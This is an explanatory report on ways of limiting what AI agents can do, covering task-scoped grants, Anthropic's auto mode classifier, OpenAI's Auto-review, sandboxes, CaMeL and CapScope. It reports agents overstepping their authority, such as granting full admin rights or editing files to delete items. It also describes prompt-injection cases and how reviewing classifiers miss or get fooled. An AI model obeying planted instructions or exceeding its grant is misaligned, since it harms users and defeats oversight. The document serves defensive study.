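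The result is impressive, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out occasional false refusals. A system that wrongly refused 3% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 100. The result also rests on the assumption that every request was unambiguous and that the user had reviewed it carefully, whereas real requests are often vaguer. Services would have to run language models and agree on a format for signed records before PAuth could work across them. Each service would also receive the request, so a shop might learn about parts of the task that concern only the bank.

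Conseca, another system that Sharma and Grossman describe, needs less cooperation from services. A separate model writes a policy for each task, and ordinary software enforces it. The model receives the user's request and other trusted information but no web pages or other outside content, so a planted instruction cannot influence the policy. In the refund task, this also means the model cannot look up the shop's address in the mailbox. PAuth avoids this problem by describing the value ("the address in the receipt") and filling it in later.

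### The refund as a task-scoped grant

A narrow version of the kettle grant might look like this:

| | Usual mail connector | Task-scoped grant |
|---|---|---|
| Search | All 40,000 messages | Sender, subject and date of messages from the past year |
| Read | Any message | The receipt |
| Send | Any number of messages to anyone | One message to the address in the receipt |
| Duration | Until the user disconnects it | Until the agent sends the message, or one hour |

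If a stranger's message tells the agent to forward a bank statement, the agent can't open the statement or write to the stranger. It also can't delete anything. These limits hold even if the message completely deceives the agent.

The grant still leaves some risks. The agent could use its one permitted message to ask the shop to refund all four purchases, because the grant limits the recipient but not the text. A refund form on the shop's website would be safer if software could restrict the agent to the kettle's order number. If the address comes from a forged receipt, the agent will write to the forger while staying within its permissions. The user can prevent this by checking the address before the agent sends anything.

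The task may also outlast the grant. When the shop replies and asks for a photo of the kettle, the agent needs permission to read the reply and open the photo, and someone has to decide whether these steps are part of the same task.

### Tightening access during a task

Access that was reasonable when granted can become too broad once an agent has read something suspicious. Microsoft announced controls for this situation on 19 October 2026 in a post by one of its vice presidents, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). The controls are for companies managing agents at work.

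EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three parts of Microsoft's controls. Dynamic Permissions ties an agent's access to its assignment and the time needed to complete it, and never gives the agent more access than the responsible employee has. Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses what the agent is doing. Dynamic Conditional Access uses that assessment to narrow access while the agent works. For example, an agent might lose the right to change data but keep the right to read it, or have to wait for a person's approval. This is less drastic than stopping the agent, but an agent that can still read data and communicate can leak it.

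The product is at an early stage. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026) tried a preview on 17 November and found that it didn't support many types of resource. Some apps returned only the message "Unable to check". One feature resembles the rules on combining powers, because it lets a company forbid the same agent from both creating invoices and approving payments. Also on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends temporary administrator-level access, previously meant for employees, to AI agents.

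### What narrow grants cost

Critics of task-scoped grants can point out that the services people use don't offer them. An agent developer cannot add a narrower scope to Gmail, but the harness can hold a broader token and enforce a narrower limit itself, as AC4A does. This protects against the model's mistakes and planted instructions, but not against an attacker who takes over the harness or steals the token, because the mail provider would still accept any request the token covers.

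Most users also won't write permissions like the one for June, so AC4A lets them describe what they want in ordinary language and has a model turn it into a permission for them to review. It can also infer the permissions from the task. In its most permissive mode, it grants whatever the model infers without asking the user, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure at all. Each more convenient option leaves more of the decision to a model, which attackers can try to manipulate too.

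A derived permission that is too wide gives the agent powers it shouldn't have, and one that is too narrow stops the task. Because PAuth refuses anything unexpected, Sharma and colleagues anticipate that most translation errors would lead to an extra question for the user rather than a breach. An extra question is the better outcome, but if questions are frequent, people may begin to approve them without reading.

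How often narrow limits interrupt legitimate work depends heavily on the design. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, a system that isolates tools from each other and uses a language model to plan which ones a task needs. On tasks with several tools, it wrongly raised an alarm in up to 20% of cases, and the share of tasks completed fell by up to 34%. Their own system, SEAgent, follows rules set in advance about which tools may pass information to which. It completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection and blocked every attack in their benchmarks. The comparison shows that large drops in task completion aren't inevitable, although developers tend to do well on tests they run themselves.

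The effort of granting access one task at a time also depends on the task. A refund has a clear end and a short list of actions. A request to monitor the inbox and deal with whatever comes up has neither, so the agent must either have broad access or repeatedly ask for more.

### What consumer products offer

Consumer assistants offer simple forms of all five methods. Users can limit access by tool when they choose which services to connect, by folder in Claude's desktop agent, and by data with an Appshot. In June 2026, Codex also let users limit access by time by allowing a website only for the current chat. Approval prompts let users approve one call at a time.

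The more precise methods have not reached these products. AC4A and PAuth are research prototypes, and Microsoft's closest equivalent is a preview for companies. None of the settings described for the main assistants lets an ordinary user restrict a mail connector to one recipient, or makes the mail provider enforce that limit. None of them works out from the user's request what access to give, then withdraws it when the task ends. Someone who wants an agent to write only to the shop still has to say so in the instructions or check the recipient before the message is sent.

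## The case for broad access with an automatic check on each action

An agent with standing access to the mailbox and the photo library could answer the shop's request for a photo of the kettle overnight, without waiting for its user. People who favour broad access are willing to give an agent this much access so that it can do work like this, and they rely on automatic review to block actions the user would have refused.

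### Why narrow access gets in the way

Agents are often most useful when they can work across several accounts. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's Claude website, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who has Claude compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira without supervision. Access to only one of those services would be of little use for this job.

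The steps of a long task also depend on what the agent finds as it works. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, overnight agents study errors, run experiments and use the results to choose the next experiment. One engineer there started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests, or proposed code changes. PAuth can fill in a missing amount later, but in tasks like these the steps themselves are unknown when the user makes the request.

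Interruptions can also weaken security, because people find ways to avoid them. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that at OpenAI, some Codex users switched to a mode with no enforced limits, and others wrote rules that allowed almost any command or approved commands they didn't understand. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the protections off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had skipped all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Users approved 97% of the prompts they received.

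A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all checks off. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, users would miss roughly 25% of them even if they never approved one by mistake. An automatic reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions but stays on in every session would do better.

### Measured benefits

Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Developers had to opt in at the time, and those who already did the most work with Claude had the most interruptions to avoid. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how large they were, how many were accepted by colleagues, or how many caused problems later. Assigning auto mode at random would test whether it increases the number of pull requests, but wouldn't measure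 their size or quality.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Auto mode probably caused most of that change, since its purpose is to remove prompts, but an agent can spend the extra time on the wrong thing.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode is the best-documented system of this kind. It has also spread since the October announcement, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

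- The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
- It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services, goes to a second model called the *classifier*.

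The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage lets Anthropic keep the first one strict without blocking large amounts of ordinary work.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on systems that other people share. The classifier also decides whether the user authorised the action, and is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode caught Claude trying to assign a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only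 access to billing data.

Anthropic withholds much of the session from the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. According to a more recent Anthropic help page, *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions and no longer receives simple file reads and searches.

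Leaving out the agent's explanations prevents it from persuading the classifier that, for example, the user had already agreed. Leaving out tool results keeps strangers' text away from the classifier, because web pages and files reach the agent as tool results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on tests for overreach. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

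The drawback is that the classifier often can't identify where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

The agent itself still reads the web pages and files, so Anthropic uses another automatic check to scan each tool result before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an attempt at prompt injection, the check leaves it in place but adds a warning to be suspicious and return to the user's request. A planted instruction that escapes this check can succeed only if it leads the agent to propose an action that the classifier accepts.

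After a block, the agent must not try to get around the decision. Approval prompts return after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total, and users cannot change these limits. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If nobody is available to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on with other work. In the March version, the run ended at that point.

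### What gets through

In Anthropic's tests in March, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The number 20 is only for illustration, but the rates are Anthropic's.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,980 | Dangerous actions allowed, of 20 |
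|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 850 | 1 or 2 |
| Both stages | About 40 | 3 or 4 |

The second stage avoids about 800 unnecessary blocks but lets through about two more dangerous actions. With both stages, auto mode blocks about 57 actions, of which about 17 are dangerous. That ratio is tolerable because the agent usually needs one retry after an unnecessary block, while a dangerous action that gets through could delete a database.

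The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, so between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions might pass. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest kind for a classifier to detect.

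Anthropic says catching 83% of these actions is a large improvement for someone who skips all checks, but concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### When earlier consent doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude proposes a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared record of earlier changes. The user asked for work on the same code but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one.

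Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is difficult because people rarely spell out every step they would accept, and a classifier that required exact permission for each one would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove.

The current rules require exact permission only for risky actions. According to Anthropic, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A user can also say "don't push", and the classifier should then block pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. However, the classifier doesn't store the instruction as a rule. It rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a permission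 rule that blocks the action.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests where consent was hard to judge. They gave Claude 128 tasks in simulated computer systems, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" where similar jobs belonged to other people or other tickets. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

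Fifty-one of those misses were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. When Claude couldn't find the command for deleting an item, it often edited the file that listed the items. The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed, missing 64 of 91 unsafe ones and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones.

The researchers emphasise that these results aren't comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Half of the tasks concerned systems where a mistake would do little harm, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and added many rules. The test still gives reason to doubt that auto mode can detect a small, precise mistake such as cancelling the wrong job, which looks like a routine action.

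### Apollo Research's test

Later in 2026, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week test. Apollo inserted synthetic dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

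Apollo then tested the new version on both the attacks it had shared with Anthropic and others it had withheld. Overall, auto mode missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. The withheld attacks are better evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic could have adjusted the classifier to the shared ones. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

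The seven per cent figure comes from attacks Apollo designed to expose failures, so it does not estimate what auto mode misses in ordinary use. Anthropic considers these attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. They may be easier to recognise than well-meant overreach, or harder if Apollo disguised them well.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists what counts as a user's authorisation among the questions developers still have to answer. A reviewer should obtain informed consent without repeatedly interrupting someone whose task runs for days.

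Anthropic's other evidence, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a comparison of real sessions and an outside test of prompt injection, favours auto mode. Willison, who described the lethal trifecta, accepts that automatic review works better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wants more independent confirmation of the results and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

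### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex uses automatic review more narrowly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works in a sandbox and needs no review for anything the sandbox allows. It must request permission for anything else, such as contacting a blocked network address or editing a file in another folder. Auto-review sends that request to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. The reviewer also handles requests to open new websites, but the user still decides whether Codex may operate a desktop program.

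OpenAI's reviewer, like Anthropic's classifier, doesn't see the main agent's private reasoning. Unlike the classifier, it does see tool results and the updates that the agent wrote for the user. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, so it could check whether job abc123 appeared in a list of the user's jobs. This access also exposes it to any hostile text in the results.

When Auto-review refuses an action, it gives a reason, and Codex must then find a much safer approach or ask the user. Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

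Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

In a separate test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, because auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from real cases. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't present it as a guarantee.

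About 93% of the 10,000 actions never reached the reviewer, which also shows how much OpenAI relies on the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues want agents to eventually earn the same permissions as employees, but write that this isn't yet possible. For now, Codex has broad freedom inside a boundary and has to ask before crossing it.

### Harm spread over several actions

A reviewer that checks actions one at a time can approve every step of a workflow the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. The last action looks harmless by itself, so the review has to include what the earlier ones did.

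*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine models as reviewers, with 30 trials for each model, on harm that was visible only by comparing two runs of an agent. When judging single actions, eight models blocked nothing, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, intervened in three trials. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When shown both runs together, eight models recognised the harm in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it in 17.

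The models could mostly recognise the problem once they had the necessary information. Auto mode's classifier receives earlier actions from the same session, which should help when the steps are close together. It would help less with an assistant that reads a bank statement in one conversation and writes to a stranger in another.

### From code to mail and shopping

Anthropic's August figures cover only Claude Code, but the company already uses the same mechanism elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that checks browser actions, such as opening a new website or entering text, against the user's original request, and *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes the same checks in Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Anthropic, automatic approval is the default in Cowork's browser side panel, though Claude still needs the user's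 approval for every action on some websites.

Some of the protection should also apply to the kettle refund. Forwarding a bank statement to a stranger doesn't match the user's request, whatever message prompted it. A classifier that reads outgoing messages could also stop the agent from requesting refunds on the other three purchases, which the task-scoped grant couldn't prevent.

Other protections depend on how programmers work. Auto mode can allow edits to code without review because programmers can usually restore the earlier version, whereas nobody can recall an email once the shop has read it. Claude Code also at first trusts only two kinds of destinations, the project folder and the online repositories linked to it. A mailbox may contain mail from thousands of legitimate correspondents, and a user who asks for a refund probably won't type the shop's address. If the classifier doesn't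 receive the receipt, it can't check whether the agent copied the address from a genuine receipt or a forged one.

Whether the user has consented to an action is also likely to be harder to judge in email and shopping than in programming. "Deal with my inbox" is vaguer than most programming requests, and deleting one wrong message would look as routine as cancelling one wrong job in the test by Ji and colleagues. When an agent shops, it can be unclear what a click will do, while the text of a shell command usually shows what the command will do. Auto mode's measured error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often it would miss a mistaken email or purchase.

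Two customers in Vorwerck's article already make exceptions to auto mode for messages to other people. Kai Zhou, the engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's work, he switches it off and checks each comment before Claude sends the review. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Claude Code users can get a similar result with an *ask rule*, which makes the harness request approval for a chosen tool even in auto mode. With such a rule on the tool that sends mail, Claude could find the receipt and write the refund request unattended, and the user would check the address and the text before it went to the shop.

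## The case for limits that do not depend on the model's judgement

An ask rule on the tool that sends mail works even when the agent and the model reviewing it are both wrong, because the harness stops every message to ask the user, whatever either model decides. People who don't trust either model with the final decision want all the important limits to work this way. The agent can then read, write and delete freely inside a closed-off space, as long as ordinary software controls what leaves it.

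### Two models can make the same mistake

A second model that reviews an agent's actions may add less protection than its own error rate suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that planted instructions fool the agent 2% of the time and that the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 0.2% of attacks succeed. But the instructions that fool the agent are probably the most convincing ones, and if the reviewer misses half of the resulting actions, 1% of attacks succeed. The protection depends on how often the reviewer fails when the agent has already failed, which a test on a general sample of harmful actions doesn't measure. An attacker can also keep rewriting an instruction until it gets past both models.

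Developers withhold some material from the reviewer to try to keep it from repeating the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive tool results, and Chrome's reviewing model receives only a description of each proposed action. As Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, this prevents web content from influencing Chrome's reviewing model directly. The agent and the reviewer can still make the same mistake for other reasons. For example, if the shop's address comes from a forged receipt, the proposed message looks normal to both.

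Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, recommends starting with deterministic limits, which are easier to audit because they give the same answer every time. It also recommends adding model-based defences on top, so the disagreement with supporters of automatic review is mostly about which layer must still work when the other fails.

### Sandboxes

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file, and a sandbox adds a check at that point. The harness starts the agent's commands under a set of restrictions, which also apply to any program those commands launch. The operating system then blocks access to any file outside the folders the agent may read or change. Rewording a command can get it past a rule in the harness, but not past this check, because every version still has to open the same file.

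For network access, many sandboxes use a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that all traffic has to pass through. The proxy checks each destination against a list and allows or refuses the connection. Limits on both files and network access are necessary, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send the contents of its permitted folder anywhere, and one with unrestricted file access can read authentication keys or change the settings of programs that run outside the sandbox.

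*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents like OpenClaw insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged system access in one loop. OpenClaw's sandbox reduces that access. According to Auth0, which sells login software, an owner who knows about the sandbox can turn it on by changing a couple of lines in the settings.

Macs have a similar check on personal data, but the Full Disk Access permission largely bypasses it (Pogorelec, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, 2026). In a test version of macOS, Apple is also splitting another broad permission, Device Control and Data Access, into two options so that users can see more clearly what they are allowing (MacRumors, *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control*, 2026).

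### Separate machines and hidden credentials

A separate computer goes further than a sandbox, since an agent can't open files that aren't on the machine. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a laptop and became nervous about how much it could access. The customer moved the agent to a dedicated Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee.

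Each of OpenAI's dots similarly runs on its own cloud computer. This protects the files on the user's laptop, but not a connected mailbox.

For the kettle refund, the separate email address would help more than the separate computer. The user could forward the receipt to the agent's address and have the agent write to the shop from there, without giving it access to the other 39,999 messages. The shop might refuse to discuss the order with someone writing from an unfamiliar address, and then the user would have to send the request personally.

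Many tasks do need the user's own accounts. Software can then keep the credential outside the agent's environment and use it on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent requests a mail search but includes no access token.
2. A program outside the sandbox checks that the request is going to the mail provider.
3. That program adds the token, sends the request and returns only the results.

This protects the token the way Chrome and ChatGPT's cloud browser protect saved passwords. Someone who copied everything in the sandbox couldn't use the account later from another computer. The agent can still misuse the account while it is connected, by making requests that the outside program accepts.

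### Text that cannot choose the next action

Sandboxes and hidden credentials offer little help when the harmful action uses access the task requires, such as permission to send mail. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this problem with CaMeL, a system that controls how information moves from one action to the next. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the parts fit together.

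In the refund example, a planning model receives the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
receipt = find_mail("kettle receipt")
address = extract(receipt, "refund address")
send_mail(address, "Please refund my kettle.")
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. At the second line, it gives the receipt to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return the address. The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security policies, which are also ordinary code.

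Suppose the receipt contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest bank statement. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't add a line to the program. It can only return a wrong address. A policy can guard against that by requiring the user's confirmation whenever a recipient's address comes from incoming mail. If a plan did attach the bank statement, another policy could block sending it to anyone not on the statement's list of permitted readers.

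Labels that record where data came from can't distinguish a genuine receipt from a forged one. Both produce an address that came from incoming mail, so a policy based on that label has to require the user's approval for both or allow both. The advantage is that the software only has to check whether text from that source may supply a recipient, without judging whether the text is an attack.

### CaMeL's successors

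CaMeL checks its policies as each tool call happens. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. These rules can also require that something eventually happens, such as a new hotel booking after the plan cancels an existing one.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) gives examples of information leaking through the tracking in CaMeL's original design and notes that no mathematical proof covers the whole system. A one-bit leak, such as whether a certain message exists, would be tolerable in most systems of this kind, but without a proof it is hard to rule out larger ones.

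*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines several CaMeL agents working together. In its example, a database agent and a coordinating agent both receive a planted instruction through tool results, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted and it can't change what they do. An email agent's planning model then reads the same instruction directly and sends private information to the attacker. CaMeL's protection depends on the planner receiving only trusted text, which can fail to hold when agents pass messages to each other.

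### Separate permissions for each helper

Programming agents often divide a job among several helpers. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a Peking University system that gives each helper its own permissions. Before any helper opens a file, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts what the task will require, and ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each helper gets a share of the permissions within that limit. The harness stores these permissions where the models can't change them and checks every tool call against those of the helper that made it.

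In the researchers' example, an attacker plants a message in the output of a software test, claiming that a signing key has changed and asking for the new one to be added to an ordinary source file. This edit would let the attacker forge logins. The helper that runs the tests may treat the message as genuine, but it doesn't have permission to edit source files. A single policy for the whole task would allow the edit, because another helper needs to change source files to fix the bug.

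To test CapScope, the researchers put one bug in each of five small Python projects and hid an instruction in one of five places, such as a comment or the test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs.

| Rules | Attacks that succeeded, of 75 | Repairs completed, of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed denylist | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
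| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The denylist blocked well-known dangers, such as commands that delete whole folders, but the attacks used ordinary project operations that weren't on it. Under CapScope, the model proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs but only three attacks succeeded, so the low success rate can't be due to the model recognising the attacks. All three came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions wider than the subtask required, or to planted text that influenced how the coordinating agent described the subtask.

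Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs without rules, but the permission check accounts for only part of the difference. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the planted action, it did so more than once, and each refusal made the model do more work. Five runs reached the 900-second limit. Without those five, the mean would be about 274 seconds, and the median for all 75 runs was 208 seconds. Every run contained an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope would slow an ordinary repair.

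Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the helper running the tests found the right correction, but the workflow didn't pass it to the helper that could make it. The other three runs fixed the bug but then ran out of time. The experiment used small projects and one model, Qwen3.5-flash, so the comparison between the four sets of rules is more informative than the exact 4% success rate.

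### The sites Chrome's agent may use

Browsers have long stopped a page on one website from reading the user's data on another, under a rule called the *same-origin policy*. An agent that can read one tab and type in another can carry data across that boundary. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* compared seven browsers with built-in agents. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious page that hijacked the agent could use it to steal content from other sites or take actions on them. The paper demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one.

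Google designed Chrome's agent to work with two lists for each session, one of sites it may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including advertisements that a permitted page loads from elsewhere. When the agent wants to open a new site, a separate model that has seen no web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. A fixed check also restricts web addresses the model writes to known public ones, so the agent can't leak a bank balance by adding it to an address.

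Software therefore enforces the lists, but a model helps to write them. If that model wrongly classed the user's bank as relevant to a kettle refund, the lists would not keep the agent out of the bank's site, and the user would have to rely on Chrome's separate confirmation for banking sites.

The first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. In August, Berschadski (2026) still described the agent as limited to relevant sites in *Future Mode Part 2*, but did not say whether Google had added the read-only list. Berschadski also wrote that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action, which is firmer than Parker's statement that the agent will try to pause.

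### Confirmation that software cannot fake

Apple has a confirmation method that even a compromised operating system can't imitate. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link between a button and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. The user confirms by double-pressing the button or, on some devices, scanning a fingerprint. Apple uses this method for Apple Pay and for pairing a certain keyboard with a Mac.

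An agent could presumably fill in an Apple Pay checkout, but it couldn't give this confirmation itself. Apple lists no equivalent for sending an email or deleting a file. Pressing the button also doesn't prove that the person read the amount.

In November 2026 Apple published details of another hardware protection, this one for the indicators that show when a camera or microphone is active. On certain new iPhones, the main operating system receives the full recording only after an isolated part of the system confirms that the indicator is bright enough and that nothing nearby obscures it, according to Pogorelec's *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (2026). *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, discusses this protection alongside CapScope as a way to stop harmful actions by agents. Apple's protection helps a user notice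 that the microphone is on, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's actions.

When Siri's model chooses an action in an app, software weighs the action's known side effects and the current situation, and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. If the user declines, the action doesn't run. Apple's engineers explain in their talk that even setting a timer can be risky, because planted text could put an instruction in the timer's label for Siri to read later. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reports that Apple's John Ternus wants Siri to offer more agentic tools, but only once Apple is sure users understand the risks.

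### What firm limits cost

Some useful tasks conflict with CaMeL's central rule. A user might want an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email asks, which means letting someone else's text choose the actions. The refund has the same problem if the shop replies asking for a photo, because the planning model couldn't have known about that step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will limit usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. That should help with long, complicated tasks, but better planning can't reveal steps that appear only in an unread message.

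An agent can also do harm through access it has been granted. If a sandbox allows connections to the user's webmail site, the agent can write to anyone, since every message goes through that site. A code-sharing site poses a similar risk because an attacker can open an account there too. Allowing the agent to email only one recipient would prevent the first problem. Bouras and colleagues warn that CapScope doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent can copy information from a file it may read to one it may change. A permitted test command can also run hostile code from the project, so CapScope still needs a sandbox around it.

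These systems protect better against planted instructions than against misunderstandings of the user's request. Models produce CaMeL's plan, CapScope's initial prediction and Chrome's judgement of which sites are relevant. Those models don't see the untrusted text, which makes them hard to hijack, but they can still misinterpret the request. If CaMeL's planner mistakenly includes refunds for all four purchases, the interpreter will carry out that plan.

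Someone also has to write the lists and policies. The company that sells the assistant can do this for a sandbox that works the same way for everyone, but it can't know which people each user is happy for an agent to contact. A policy that asks about every new recipient brings back many of the interruptions that broad access was meant to avoid.

### What consumers already have

| Mechanism | Available in 2026 | What it still allows |
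|---|---|---|
| File and network limits | Claude's desktop agent, Codex, OpenClaw if the owner turns on the sandbox | Damage inside permitted folders, leaks through permitted addresses |
| Separate machine | ChatGPT dots, or a spare computer | Misuse of connected accounts |
| Passwords hidden from the model | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Chrome | Misuse of an account after sign-in |
| Limits on websites | Chrome, ChatGPT's cloud browser | Harmful actions on permitted sites |
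| Hardware confirmation | Apple Pay | Payments made another way |
| Control of data flow, as in CaMeL | Research systems | Wrong plans, forged details that a policy accepts |
| Separate permissions for each helper, as in CapScope | Research prototype for programming | Misuse of permissions a helper needs |

The controls available to consumers mostly limit where an agent can go and what it can take with it. Controls on which information can influence the agent's choice of action are still largely confined to research. Google names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for Chrome's reviewing model, but that model judges whether an action fits the user's goal, and it can be wrong. So a Chrome user who asks for the kettle refund doesn't get CaMeL's assurance that text on a web page cannot add a step to the task.

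## The case for letting banks and websites decide what agents may do

A bank doesn't have to trust the user's browser, sandbox or agent, because it can refuse a transfer on its own servers. Some people would also let the bank decide which agents may enter an account, even if the account holder has approved one.

### Why a user's consent may not be enough

A user who gives an agent a bank login is partly risking the bank's money. If the login leaks and a thief empties the account, the bank usually has to refund most of the loss. It also has to investigate the complaint, whoever is at fault. Because the user gets the convenience and bears only part of the cost, the user's agreement isn't enough to show that the risk is worth taking.

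The bank also can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief. Banks detect fraud partly by noticing logins from an unfamiliar computer or behaviour unlike the customer's. A dot that signs in from OpenAI's cloud uses the right password on an unfamiliar computer, as does a thief who has stolen the password. If the bank relaxes its checks to let agents in, it also makes theft easier.

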